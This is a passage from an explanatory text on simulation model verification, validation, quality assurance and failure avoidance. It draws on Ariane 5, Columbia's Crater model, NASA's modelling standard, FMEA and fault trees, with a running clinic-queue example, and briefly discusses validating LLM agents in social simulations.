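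The alignment software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The standby unit shut down, followed less than a tenth of a second later by the active unit. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

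Engineers had considered this kind of overflow, found seven variables at risk and protected four. Protecting all seven would have conflicted with a target of keeping the computer's workload under 80%, and they reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anybody had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

Checking the Ariane unit against its specification would not have helped, because the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that specification. The supplier was also following its instructions when it made the processor stop after any detected exception. Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software, by contrast, departed from a correct specification.

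Two kinds of test could have revealed the problem. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's predicted flight, which the board concluded would have exposed the failure. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software stand-ins for the two units. They had planned to include the real electronics and software but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully qualified and partly because the test signals would not have been precise enough. As a result, no test before the flight ran the real unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. When investigators later ran such a test, the software failed just as it had in flight.

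The board accepted the technical reasons for using stand-ins, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. It also noted that the unit's specification did not list the operating limits created by the software's design, and it wanted such a list to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Without a written list, engineers who reuse a component can hardly keep within its validated range.

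### The argument that validation is impossible

Ariane 5's designers could have tested their unit under realistic conditions before the flight, but people who model groundwater or nuclear waste over very long periods cannot run such a test. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Several of their examples come from Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury high-level nuclear waste.

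By verification they mean a demonstration that a model is true, which is much more than a check against a specification. Their argument has five steps:

1. People can demonstrate that a proposition is true only in a closed system, where they have established every component independently and know it to be correct.
2. Models of natural systems are never closed. Hydrologists measure the properties of rock at a limited number of points, on a much smaller scale than the blocks in their models, and the measurements themselves depend on assumptions.
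3. When a model disagrees with observations, its builders often cannot tell which assumption is at fault. When it agrees, a different model might agree equally well, or two errors might have cancelled out.
4. Inferring from agreement that the model is true is therefore a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. If a woman always stays at home when it rains, finding her at home does not prove that it is raining.
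5. Agreement can therefore only confirm a model, which means making it more probable, and confirmation is always partial.

Oreskes and colleagues accept the word "valid" for a general computer code that is consistent and has no detectable flaws, but they object to using it for results about a particular site. They mainly criticize official definitions such as the US Department of Energy's, under which validation establishes that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

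They also give separate reasons not to trust predictions. Small errors in the inputs may be harmless over the period covered by records but grow large over a longer one, and the natural system may itself change. They cite a review of five studies that compared earlier groundwater predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Five studies is a small sample, but it provides evidence of how such models perform, which the logical argument cannot.

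Holding back some data for a later test does not satisfy Oreskes and colleagues either, because they observe that models almost always need more adjustment at that stage, which makes the test another round of calibration. They call the result of such repeated adjustment "forced empirical adequacy". This could easily happen at the clinic. If the next 20 days averaged 36 minutes and the analyst responded by lowering *C*² to 1.48, the new records would no longer be independent and the practice would need another set.

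### Validity relative to a purpose

Rykiel replies that modellers should use "validation" to mean showing that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that it is true. He agrees that a comparison with data cannot prove a model's scientific content, and says that nobody can validate the theoretical part of a model. But people build most simulation models for practical purposes, and a model with the wrong mechanism can still predict well enough to be useful.

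Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this answer in their notes. Analysts at Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in that case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues reply that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Another hydrologist, Tsang, had suggested validating models for a specific process, site or range of use. Oreskes and colleagues object that more than one model would still fit the data, and they ask who decides how much accuracy is acceptable.

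The clinic example can help show how much it matters that several models fit the same data. Making consultations more variable is only one way to get the model from 30 minutes to 41. The analyst could instead keep the exponential distribution and either make the average consultation 14 seconds longer or raise the arrival rate from 10 to about 10.5 patients an hour. The following table shows each version's results if the practice hires a second doctor, and if it keeps one doctor and gets 10% more patients. The figures for two doctors are approximate.

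| Change that produces 41 minutes | Average time with a second doctor | Average time with 10% more patients |
|---|---|---|
| More variable consultations (*C*² = 1.88) | 6.5 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Longer consultations (5.23 minutes) | 6.5 minutes | 129 minutes |
| More arrivals (10.5 an hour) | 6.2 minutes | 146 minutes |

All three versions fit the average from the 20 days perfectly. The manager can decide about a second doctor without knowing which version is right, because it makes almost no difference to that decision. But if a new housing estate is about to bring in 10% more patients, the versions' predictions differ by an hour, and the manager can't use the recorded average to choose between them.

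Rykiel is right that a model can be good enough for a decision without being true. But a good fit does not by itself show that the model is good enough, as Oreskes and colleagues point out. Whether their objection matters in practice depends on the use. Analysts can look into this by comparing the results of several models that fit the data on the question at hand, though they may miss a fitting model that nobody has thought of.

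If the three versions of the clinic's model disagree about something important, the practice can also time more consultations and count more arrivals. Hydrologists often can't collect the extra data they need. At a waste site, drilling enough holes to measure the rock everywhere could change how water flows through it, and nobody can wait to see how the repository performs in the distant future. When validity is defined by purpose, a model has to be adequate rather than true, but people still need evidence that it is adequate. For predictions that far ahead they may never have enough, so it seems fairer to call the model "confirmed", which claims less than "validated".

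### Models of people

Oreskes and colleagues suspected that their argument also applied to many biological and economic models. In an agent-based model, each simulated person, or agent, has its own characteristics and follows rules, and the modeller observes how the group behaves. These models are a difficult case for either side because people are hard to measure, they respond to one another, and large-scale behaviour can emerge that nobody wrote into the rules.

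Aros and McDonald (2023), in *Squashing Bugs and Improving Design*, describe WRENCH, a model that simulates encounters between security forces and civilians. Each civilian has variables for fear, anger, hostile intent and belief in the legitimacy of the forces. Many parts of the model have no corresponding real-world data, and there are too few data to validate its output in the traditional way. The team relies on published research, experts' judgement of whether the behaviour looks right, and "data farming", which means running large planned experiments over many combinations of inputs.

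These experiments show which inputs have the most influence, and therefore where better data would help most. When a result is surprising, the team first looks for a mistake in the code and then for one in the conceptual model. Only after ruling out both does it consider that the result may be valid emergent behaviour. This order is sensible, but the checks cannot replace observing a crowd, because a model with no detectable mistakes may still behave unlike real people.

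Other teams have had more evidence to compare their models with. In *Panel on Ethical Constraints on Validation, Verification, and Application of Simulation* (Tolk, Lane and colleagues, 2021), LeRon Shults describes a model of escalating violence between two religious groups. His team analysed 20,000 runs and found that the most common conditions for escalation matched those in the Northern Ireland Troubles, which lasted 30 years, and the Gujarat riots, which lasted about three days. Shults claims that the model has some external validity, but not that it can predict. In Davis's terms, the match is evidence for postdiction, from only two cases. Some news outlets still sensationalised the findings, so stating the intended use carefully did not control how other people presented the model.

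In the same panel, Wesley Wildman describes a model of COVID-19 on university campuses. Universities' records on students and classes were private, so his team used public data and released a model that any university could download. The universities that most needed it could not afford to build their own and were also the least likely to have time to enter their own data. Wildman acknowledges that the model is less well validated for a university that relies on the public data. His team had no measure of how much less, and he doubts that anyone could construct one. A university using the model as supplied would be trusting, as the Ariane engineers did, that its conditions were close enough to those already tested.

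Researchers have recently begun to replace the agents' written rules with large language models, so that each agent decides what to do by generating text. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed this work. Törnberg had already co-written a study that used language models to compare news feed algorithms on simulated social media. The review appeared in a journal in 2026 under a new title, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

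Each of Sargent's three parts of validation helps explain why this is hard. Conceptual validation is difficult because a language model's tendencies are spread over billions of numbers, so experts have no written rule of behaviour to criticise. With an ordinary agent-based model, they can dispute a stated assumption, such as that frightened people follow their group leader.

Data validity is a problem because a language model's training text may describe the events that the simulation is supposed to reproduce. One of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg cite simulates the world wars with language models. Their training text includes many histories of both wars, so if the simulated countries form the alliances of 1914, the models may be repeating those histories. A match with events that happened after the training data ends would be better evidence that the simulation is valid.

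Language-model agents can look convincing in operational validation because they are fluent. Asking people whether the agents seem believable tests only face validity. An agent can explain very well why it voted for a policy even if real people in its position would have voted against it. Operational validation therefore needs to compare what the agents do with what those people do. This comparison has to be repeated when the simulation switches to a new language model, because Sargent requires fresh verification and validation after any change.

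*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to check that their results are robust before drawing conclusions about society. One way to do this is to repeat a simulation with reworded instructions or a different language model and see whether the conclusion holds. If rewording the instructions reverses the conclusion, the simulation provides little evidence about society. If the conclusion holds, researchers still need to compare it with data from real people, because language models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake.

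## Quality assurance: making the whole study meet stated criteria

A study can still go wrong after the practice has verified its clinic model and validated it against fresh records. The analyst might run an old copy of the program, or forget to tell the manager that the model assumes no patient leaves without seeing the doctor. Quality assurance extends the checking to the study's goals, data, experiments, documentation, staff and management.

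### A grid for the clinic

Ören wrote his 1981 article because he thought the growing use of simulation for large and complex systems called for a systematic way to assess the studies. He judges each component of a study separately and distinguishes a model from its parameter values. At the clinic, the exponential distribution is part of the model, while the average of 5 minutes is a parameter value. Timing some consultations could show that the average is right but the distribution is wrong.

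One way to use his frame is as a grid, with the elements of the study down the side and the criteria along the top. The following version for the clinic has three simplified criteria and some empty cells.

| Element | Suits the practice's goal | Agrees with the real clinic | Follows sound technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the records cover the mornings that patients complain about? | Did the receptionist log each arrival when it happened? | Has somebody kept the original log as well as the corrected one? |
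| Model | Can the manager try out a second doctor in it? | Do consultation lengths follow the assumed distribution? | Is there a written reason for each assumption? |
| Parameter values | | Is the average consultation really 5 minutes? | Did the analyst fit and test them on different days? |
| Experiment | Does each run start with an empty waiting room? | Does the clinic ever get the arrival rates in the runs? | Are there enough runs to tell one doctor from two? |
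| Program | | | Does it give 30 minutes in the case with an exact answer? |
| Results | Are they accurate enough to decide about a second doctor? | Do they match the recorded days? | Does the report give an interval as well as an average? |

Verification covers the question about the program, and validation covers most of the column about the real clinic. Many of the other questions are easy to answer but also easy to forget. An empty cell may mean that the question makes no sense or that nobody has thought of it yet, and the analyst should find out which. Ören also assesses the methods. For instance, the practice might ask whether it needed a simulation when a formula gives the long-run average.

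### Quality indicators

The grid has no row for the people who do the work. Balci (2004), in *Quality Assessment, Verification, and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Applications*, includes them by judging quality from three perspectives: the product, the process that created it, and the project, which covers the organisation and its staff.

"Quality" is too vague to assess directly, so Balci divides it into broad indicators such as dependability, functionality and usability, and keeps dividing those until experts can assess each one. For the clinic program, usability includes the quality of the documentation, which in turn includes whether a new receptionist can change the arrival rate using only the manual. The practice can test this by having one try. Accuracy, which people assess through verification and validation, is one of dozens of indicators and affects both reliability and functionality.

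Balci has a similar hierarchy for a model's written requirements, which should be complete and testable, among other things. "Radar search pulse rate must be 10" is incomplete because it omits "per second". A requirement that the clinic model predict waits accurately would be untestable, but the practice could test whether the model's average wait is within 5 minutes of the recorded average.

A good process helps people avoid mistakes, or catch them before they reach the product. For the project, Balci points to a Carnegie Mellon University scheme that rates the maturity of organisations from 1 to 5. An organisation at level 3 has defined and documented its processes for verification, validation, training and risk management, among others. Balci adds that the result still depends on how well the organisation carries out these processes and on whom it employs.

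Balci, Nance and colleagues (2002) explain the value of such indirect evidence in *Expanding Our Horizons in Verification, Validation, and Accreditation Research and Practice*. Nobody can test a large model completely, so people need other reasons to trust its accuracy. For example, if a program is easy to test, the tests it has passed should count for more. This is reasonable, but a tidy, well-documented clinic model can still have the wrong distribution of consultation lengths.

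### Independent review and accreditation

An analyst who reviews her own model will probably find her own assumptions obvious. Balci and colleagues recommend a reviewer who is independent in three ways:

- Technical independence means that the reviewer decides what to examine and in what order.
- Managerial independence means that the reviewer reports to the sponsor (the customer who ordered the model) without going through the developer.
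- Financial independence means that the reviewer has a separate budget and does not rely on the developer's.

A developer can achieve some independence in-house, with a quality group or a subcontractor that reports to senior management separately from the modelling team. Balci and colleagues hold that only a reviewer hired by the sponsor is truly independent. The same problem of independence arises in audits of AI developers. Balci and colleagues advise sponsors to hire the reviewer when development starts, so that the developer can correct mistakes early. However, a reviewer who spends two years alongside the developers may come to share their assumptions.

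Independence also causes friction with developers, who control the program and its documentation. Some withhold them because they see the review as an appraisal that could lose them future work. Balci and colleagues want sponsors to require cooperation in the contract. They also warn that a decision based on a plan covering only 30% of a model deserves little confidence, however well the reviewer carries out the plan.

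After the review, an authority decides whether to accredit the model, in the US Department of Defense's sense of the word. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) instead defines accreditation as formal recognition that a person or body is competent to carry out specific tasks. It defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. If a health authority hired an inspector who confirmed in writing that the clinic model met its requirements, ISO would call that certification. Accreditation would be a higher body's decision that the inspector was competent to judge models.

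It matters whether a certificate accredits a model or an inspector, because the two are evidence of different things. In 2002, Balci and colleagues noted that no authority yet checked the competence of the people who assessed the Department of Defense's models. They also asked, but did not answer, who would be liable if an approved model led to a costly wrong decision.

### Columbia and the Crater model

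On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers used a damage model called Crater while the shuttle was in orbit.

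Crater predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Its equation is:

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *ρ*^0.27 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *τ*^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, *ρ* is its density, and *V* is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile. *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *τ* are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. For debris of the same shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

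Engineers had tested Crater with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, about 50 cubic centimetres, fired at single tiles. They had not tried larger pieces because they did not believe debris that big could ever hit the shuttle. The analysts now estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 20 litres, 400 times that of the largest test piece. The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the ranges listed for the equation, but the analysts entered a diameter of 6 inches when the upper limit was 2. According to the board, nobody knows how precise Crater is outside its validated limits.

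Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which meant that hot gas might reach the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this because Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, and because the equation ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* quotes the report in which Boeing's engineers told NASA that the program was "designed to be conservative".

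The point about the denser layer had some physical basis, but the engineers could not use it to estimate how much shallower the damage would be. The point about the tests was weaker, because Crater's tendency to overpredict had been found in tests with the same small projectiles. The engineers were extrapolating the model's bias as well as its prediction, and they had no evidence that it would still overpredict the damage from debris 400 times larger.

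The wing's leading edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, and the analysts assessed it with a similar algorithm, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. According to the algorithm, debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the material, and on one possible path the foam would have hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this conclusion, but nobody did another analysis. The team never fully explained its assumptions and uncertainty to the mission's managers.

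The board concluded, in a passage published by Spaceflight Now, that the foam had made a hole in the leading edge and that superheated air entered through it. Crater's alarming result was about a different part of the wing, so believing it would not have shown anyone where the hole was. But believing it might have made the case for photographing the wing in orbit harder to refuse. The board counted three requests for images, and NASA's managers declined to obtain any.

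Nothing in the board's account suggests that Crater calculated its equation incorrectly, and it had passed its tests within its limits. The weaknesses were in other parts of the study. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and a certificate from Boeing, but had used the program only twice before and had reservations about using it for this foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts who had previously done it. After Ariane 5, investigators had asked for written lists of each critical device's operating limits. Crater's test conditions were on record, but the engineers still used it far outside them.

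### NASA's modelling standard

NASA issued an interim modelling standard in 2006 and a full version in 2008. The standard grew out of a 2004 assessment of how the accident board's findings applied across the agency. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is revision B (NASA-STD-7009B), and a separate handbook (NASA, 2026) gives guidance on complying with it. The standard has 43 requirements and covers every model that supports critical decisions, which are those that may significantly affect human safety or mission success.

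Anyone who uses a model outside its permitted uses or validated range must attach a warning to the results, stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and with what likely consequences. For the foam, Crater's users would have had to warn that the debris was 400 times larger than anything in the tests and that the size of the error was unknown. Analysts must also report their own qualifications and tell decision makers how uncertain the results are, or admit that they have no estimate. Recording the units of every quantity, the kind of information that was wrong on Mars Climate Orbiter, was only a recommendation until the 2024 revision made it compulsory.

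The standard also requires people to assess eleven factors that affect a model's credibility. Five concern its development: the origin of the data, verification, validation, technical review, and the management of the process. The other six concern a particular use of the model. The 2024 revision separated the two groups because the people who use a model often did not build it.

NASA suggests five levels for each factor, from 0 for insufficient evidence to 4 for the strongest. For validation, they are roughly as follows:

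- **Level 1:** The conceptual model is sound and addresses the problem.
- **Level 2:** At least some important outputs agree with measurements from a representative system.
- **Level 3:** All important outputs agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range.
- **Level 4:** All outputs agree with measurements from the real system in its actual environment, over the whole range.

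To reach a level, the model has to meet every condition for it. At levels 2 to 4, analysts may also compare the model with a more detailed one that has reached the same level.

### Scoring a study

Suppose two practices use the clinic model, and an assessor scores each study on the six factors for use. Practice A wants to plan for an influenza epidemic, but earlier studies covered only ordinary weeks. Practice B wants to plan an ordinary week with slightly different opening hours.

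| Factor | What the assessor looks at | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use assessment | Closeness to permitted and earlier uses | 1 | 3 |
| Input pedigree | Origin and quality of the input data | 4 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | How well the analyst has estimated it | 4 | 3 |
| Robustness | Knowledge of which inputs change the results most | 4 | 3 |
| Technical review | Independence and scope of the review | 2 | 3 |
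| Process management | Control of the work and its records | 4 | 3 |
| Average | | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Practice A's study is less trustworthy, even though its average is higher. The model assumes that patients wait however long the queue gets. In an epidemic many may go home, and then the predicted waits will be wrong no matter how carefully the analyst traced the input data. The reviewers may not have raised the problem, because an internal review can reach level 2 without covering the use assessment.

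NASA advises against combining the scores because the factors are largely independent. An average would also have no clear meaning, since the levels are only ranks and nothing in their definitions makes the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 3 to 4. NASA advises each project to set a threshold for every factor and report the gaps. If every threshold is 3, Practice A falls short by two levels on use and one on review, while Practice B meets all six thresholds.

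Summarizing each study by its lowest score would rank the studies correctly here, but the manager would not know what was wrong. The practice might fix a score of 1 for input data by counting arrivals for a week, but a score of 1 for use calls for a different response.

The use of Crater during Columbia's flight could have scored no more than 1 for use assessment, because it departed so far from earlier uses. A low score might not have changed any decision, because the standard does not set minimum levels. It requires only that people determine the levels and report them.

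### The paperwork objection

Critics of quality assurance say that it produces documents without producing better models. NASA's standard offers some support for this criticism. Of its 43 requirements, 28 oblige a project to keep records and another nine govern what reports to decision makers contain. Only two explicitly require people to verify and validate the model. The standard does not require technical reviews, and it states that a requirement to record an activity does not make the activity compulsory. A project could therefore meet part of the standard by recording that it had done no sensitivity analysis.

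Columbia also supports the critics up to a point. Boeing had trained and certified the engineer, and Crater was certified for small debris, but this did not prevent the program from being used on a piece of foam the size of a suitcase.

But a record of something left undone can still be useful if it reaches the person making the decision. Columbia's managers never got a full account of the assumptions behind the leading-edge analysis, a problem that NASA's reporting requirements address. A manager who reads that nobody has tested a model on large debris can ask for more evidence, such as a photograph. Records also help people who join a study later, as the Houston engineer did with Crater.

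It is much harder to show that quality assurance improves models in general. Balci and colleagues say people should expect a model from an organisation at maturity level 3 to be more credible than one from level 1, but they do not measure whether it is more accurate. They also report that very little of the practical experience had been published by 2002, partly because much of the work was secret and partly because contractors had no money or incentive to write it up. Robinson (2002) described the quality of simulations, apart from their validity, as poorly understood.

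Accident reports are detailed, but investigators write them only after something goes wrong. They do not show how often a review or a warning prevented a failure, or how many careless studies turned out well. A fair test would compare similar studies with and without quality assurance and check their predictions against what happened later. Even then, organisations that can afford thorough quality assurance can probably also afford better analysts, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

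Balci and colleagues cite an estimate from software engineering that testing and other quality assessment take up 50 to 60% of the effort of producing a large system. Balci argues for quality assurance largely because it increases confidence in a model, but if it does so without making the model more accurate, people become more likely to commit a Type II error by accepting invalid results.

The case is strongest for requirements that give a decision maker a specific, relevant fact, such as the warning about a model's validated range. Columbia shows how such a fact can be lost, and supplying it takes little effort. The case for scoring process management or organisational maturity is plausible but rests mostly on analogy with other kinds of engineering.

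## Failure avoidance: starting from what could go wrong

NASA wrote its rule about warnings only after the Columbia accident showed why people needed them. In failure avoidance, analysts try to find such problems before they cause an accident. They start from a bad outcome, such as the practice turning down a second doctor its patients need, and ask how the study could lead to it. Quality assurance starts from criteria already stated, so it can easily miss a problem nobody has thought of.

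### The case for another activity

Ören and Yilmaz argued in 2009 that simulation, like other sophisticated products, can fail in several ways, and that people who want its full benefits have to control the sources of failure. Analysts already verify and validate models and assure their quality for this reason. Ören and Yilmaz want them to practise failure avoidance too, especially in advanced studies that combine software agents with systems engineering. The handbook by Ören and colleagues repeats this argument.

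The idea behind this argument predates it. The handbook cites an article by Annino and Russell on the ten most frequent causes of failure in simulation analysis. They include using an unverified model, but also unachievable goals, poor communication and missing documentation.

Ören groups the common mistakes under five headings: modelling, experimentation, computerization (mainly programming), project management and users' expectations. Assuming exponential consultation times at the clinic is a modelling mistake if real ones follow another distribution, and the missing subtraction in the queue counter is a programming mistake. An analyst who reports the long-run average to a practice that opens with an empty waiting room makes an experimentation mistake. Boeing made a project management mistake when it moved the Crater work to Houston without consulting the experienced analysts. A manager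 who expects the model to predict the wait on a particular Tuesday has the wrong expectations, even if the rest of the study is sound.

An organisation with broad enough quality assurance criteria could cover all five items on the list, so the list alone does not show that quality assurance is insufficient. Balci's version already covers the project and its staff, and NASA's standard covers what decision makers learn about a model's limits. Users' expectations are the most likely to be missed, because users may form them long after the analysts have finished. The better argument for failure avoidance is that starting from a bad outcome may help people discover which criteria they need.

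### Simulation as a tool and as a hazard

"Failure avoidance" can mean using simulation to avoid failures in a real system, or avoiding failures in the simulation study itself. For example, a hospital might simulate an epidemic to find out where it would run short of beds, and its analysts might look for ways the study could mislead the hospital. Yilmaz and Ören discuss the two meanings separately, and Ören kept the distinction in his Vienna talk.

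Avoiding failures in the hospital depends partly on avoiding them in the study. If the simulated epidemic leaves out staff who fall ill, the hospital may wrongly conclude that it is prepared, then find that it has enough beds but too few nurses.

The supply-chain work by Longo and Ören shows how easily the two meanings are confused. They propose extending a simulation of a supply-chain node, such as a container port, to study smugglers who hide material for terrorism in containers, attacks on the port's equipment, the scanning of containers, and trends in how much of the port's capacity customers use. All of these are new uses for the simulation, and one purpose of studying the trends is to help the port market its spare capacity, which has little to do with failure.

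Their proposal about maintenance is different because it concerns a weakness in the study itself. A study that leaves out equipment repairs may be unfit for deciding how much to spend on maintenance. Somebody could have found this weakness by asking how the port might make a bad decision about repairs.

### Rules, agents and inputs

According to Ören and colleagues, failure avoidance matters most in studies that use agents or rule-based artificial intelligence, in the handling of inputs, and in the systems engineering of the study as a whole. In all three, parts that are individually correct can still be wrong in combination.

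Suppose the analyst adds a simulated receptionist who follows written rules. One rule is to send new patients home until the next day if more than eight people are waiting. Another is never to send a feverish child home. Both are reasonable, but they contradict each other when a feverish child arrives and nine people are waiting. The receptionist's action may then depend on which rule the programmer wrote first. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, few enough for a program to check every one for contradictions and for cases that no rule covers.

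The check is out of date as soon as anybody adds a rule. Ören raised this problem in the 1980s for systems that acquire rules by learning. *Some Citations About the Scientific Work of Tuncer I. Ören* includes Khoshnevis and Parisay's summary of his 1986 argument that people need to check a knowledge base for consistency every time it learns something. It also includes a report of a 1988 lecture in which he asked how to design models that people can audit and that automatically produce a record for the auditor, which here would show which rule led to the child being sent home.

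Autonomous agents choose their own actions, so they can respond to one another in ways the modeller did not plan. Suppose simulated patients check a clinic's waiting time on their phones and stay away if it is over 40 minutes. If the displayed figure is half an hour old, many patients will stay away after the queue has cleared, then arrive together when the display catches up. The simulated queue will swing between empty and overcrowded even though every patient follows a sensible rule. The analyst then has to find out whether real patients would do this or whether the swings come from unrealistically assuming that everyone checks the same display. Yilmaz and Ören also single out agents with personality, emotions and cultural background. Modellers of these agents have to decide, often with little data, how something like fear changes a choice.

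An agent's inputs can come from outside or from the agent itself. The waiting time on the phone is an externally generated input, and an analyst can check whether it is current and within a plausible range. A patient's expectation that Monday mornings are always busy is an internally generated input, which is harder to check because no outside source supplied it. The patient may have formed it from two bad Mondays and may never return to find out that it is wrong.

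### Working forwards and backwards

Ören and Yilmaz list places to look for problems. Safety engineers have developed more systematic methods, which analysts can apply to simulation studies as well as machines.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from each part to its consequences. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. In a common modern form, it has six steps:

1. List the parts of a system or the steps of a process.
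2. List the ways in which each could fail, which are its failure modes.
3. Trace the effects of each failure mode on the next step and on the final outcome.
4. List the possible causes and any existing checks.
5. Rate the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detecting it, usually from 1 to 10.
6. Change the design where the ratings are worst, and rate it again.

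Here are three rows of such an analysis for the clinic study, with invented ratings.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receptionist logs arrivals in batches | The practice hires a doctor it does not need | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |
| The analyst runs an old copy of the program | The report gives a slightly wrong time | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
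| Somebody applies the model to an influenza week | Very ill patients wait for hours | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |

Engineers have traditionally multiplied the three ratings and dealt with the highest product first. In this case they would start with the unneeded doctor, even though somebody could die in the influenza week. The ratings are only ranks, so multiplying them makes no more sense than averaging the levels in NASA's credibility assessment. In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the multiplication with priority tables, which give the most weight to severity.

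FMEA also considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations. Fault tree analysis can include them. H. A. Watson developed it at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with an unwanted outcome, asks what would directly cause it, and joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough or an AND gate if all of them are needed. The analyst repeats this for each cause until reaching causes that people can act on.

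Suppose the outcome is that the practice turns down a doctor it needs. For that to happen, the predicted time at the clinic must be too low, the practice must skip the comparison with its records (event D), and the manager must accept the figure without question (event E). The prediction could be too low because the receptionist stops logging arrivals on the busiest mornings (event A) or because the analyst types 4 minutes instead of 5 for the average consultation (event B). The outcome is therefore (A or B) and D and E.

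Expanding this gives two combinations, ADE and BDE. Engineers call them minimal cut sets because removing any event from either would prevent the outcome. Since D is in both, a compulsory comparison seems to block both, while a better log would block only ADE.

But the tree is wrong about the log. If the busiest mornings are missing from it, the predicted and recorded times will both be too low, and they will agree. A and E are then enough to cause the outcome even if the practice compares the times. Drawing the tree makes it easier to ask whether the checks share a cause, but it doesn't show whether they do. Because events may share a cause, it is also risky to multiply their probabilities through a tree as if they were independent.

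### A surge at the clinic

The clinic's formula doesn't work for the influenza week. If 13 patients arrive in an hour, it gives an average time of 1/(12 − 13), or minus one hour.

The derivation assumed that the number of patients in the clinic settles to a steady average. With 13 arriving every hour and a doctor who can see only 12, the queue instead grows by about one patient an hour for as long as the surge lasts. The number of patients has no long-run average, so the formula's output is meaningless.

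Nobody is likely to believe a negative time, but other outputs look plausible. The variance of the time is 1/(μ − λ)², which equals 1 here, so the reported standard deviation would be 60 minutes. The simulation program gives no obvious sign of trouble either. If the analyst discarded the first 1,000 patients and averaged the next 10,000, as the Blacksburg consultants did with their vehicles, the result would be roughly 40 hours. Averaging the next 20,000 instead would give more than 70 hours, because the result depends mostly on how long the program runs.

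The formula can also mislead below 12 arrivals an hour. At 11.5 it gives an average visit of two hours, which is correct in the long run. But if the waiting room is empty at nine, patients who arrive by noon will spend only about 21 minutes at the clinic on average, because a queue this busy takes many days of continuous opening to reach its long-run length.

A guard is a piece of code that checks inputs and refuses the ones the program cannot handle. For this formula, it could work as follows:

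1. Refuse an arrival rate or consultation length that is not a positive number, and show the user the units.
2. Multiply the arrivals per hour by the average consultation in hours to get the load on the doctor. Refuse if the load is 1 or more.
3. Repeat the calculation with the top of the 95% interval for the arrival rate. With a rate known only to within 3%, as in the earlier example, this rules out anything above about 11.65 an hour.
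4. Ask whether the user wants the long-run average or the average for one session. Refuse to use the formula for a session.
5. After any refusal, give the reason, record the attempt and, if the inputs are usable, offer a simulation that starts with an empty waiting room and covers one session.

At 13 arrivals an hour, the practice can expect 39 patients in a three-hour morning. In the simulation in step 5, these patients spend an average of about 27 minutes at the practice, and the last of them spends about 42 minutes there on average. On an ordinary morning with 30 patients, the average for all patients is about 16 minutes. The simulation can therefore answer the practice's question about the surge, and the guard prevents the practice from using the wrong method to answer it.

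If the guard refused by returning zero, a spreadsheet might include that zero in a monthly average. The limit in step 2 has to include a load of exactly 1, because the formula divides by zero there. A tester should therefore try 11.99, 12 and 12.01 arrivals an hour with step 3 switched off. The guard is also a program, and a fault in it could make people trust results they would otherwise have questioned.

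The guard checks the arithmetic, but not whether patients in an epidemic would wait as the model assumes or whether consultations would take longer. The 27-minute figure therefore still needs a warning about the model's validated range.

Whether stopping is safe depends on what the rest of the system needs at that moment. Refusing is safe here because the practice can take another day to decide, but Ariane 5 still needed the processor that stopped.

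### Unsafe control without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a method around this last point. FMEA and fault trees mostly deal with parts that fail, but accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a control problem. Analysts using her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), identify commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then work out why someone or something might give them.

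The practice could connect its model to a text-messaging system. When the predicted wait was too long, the program would tell patients who were about to leave home to come later. The analysis has four steps.

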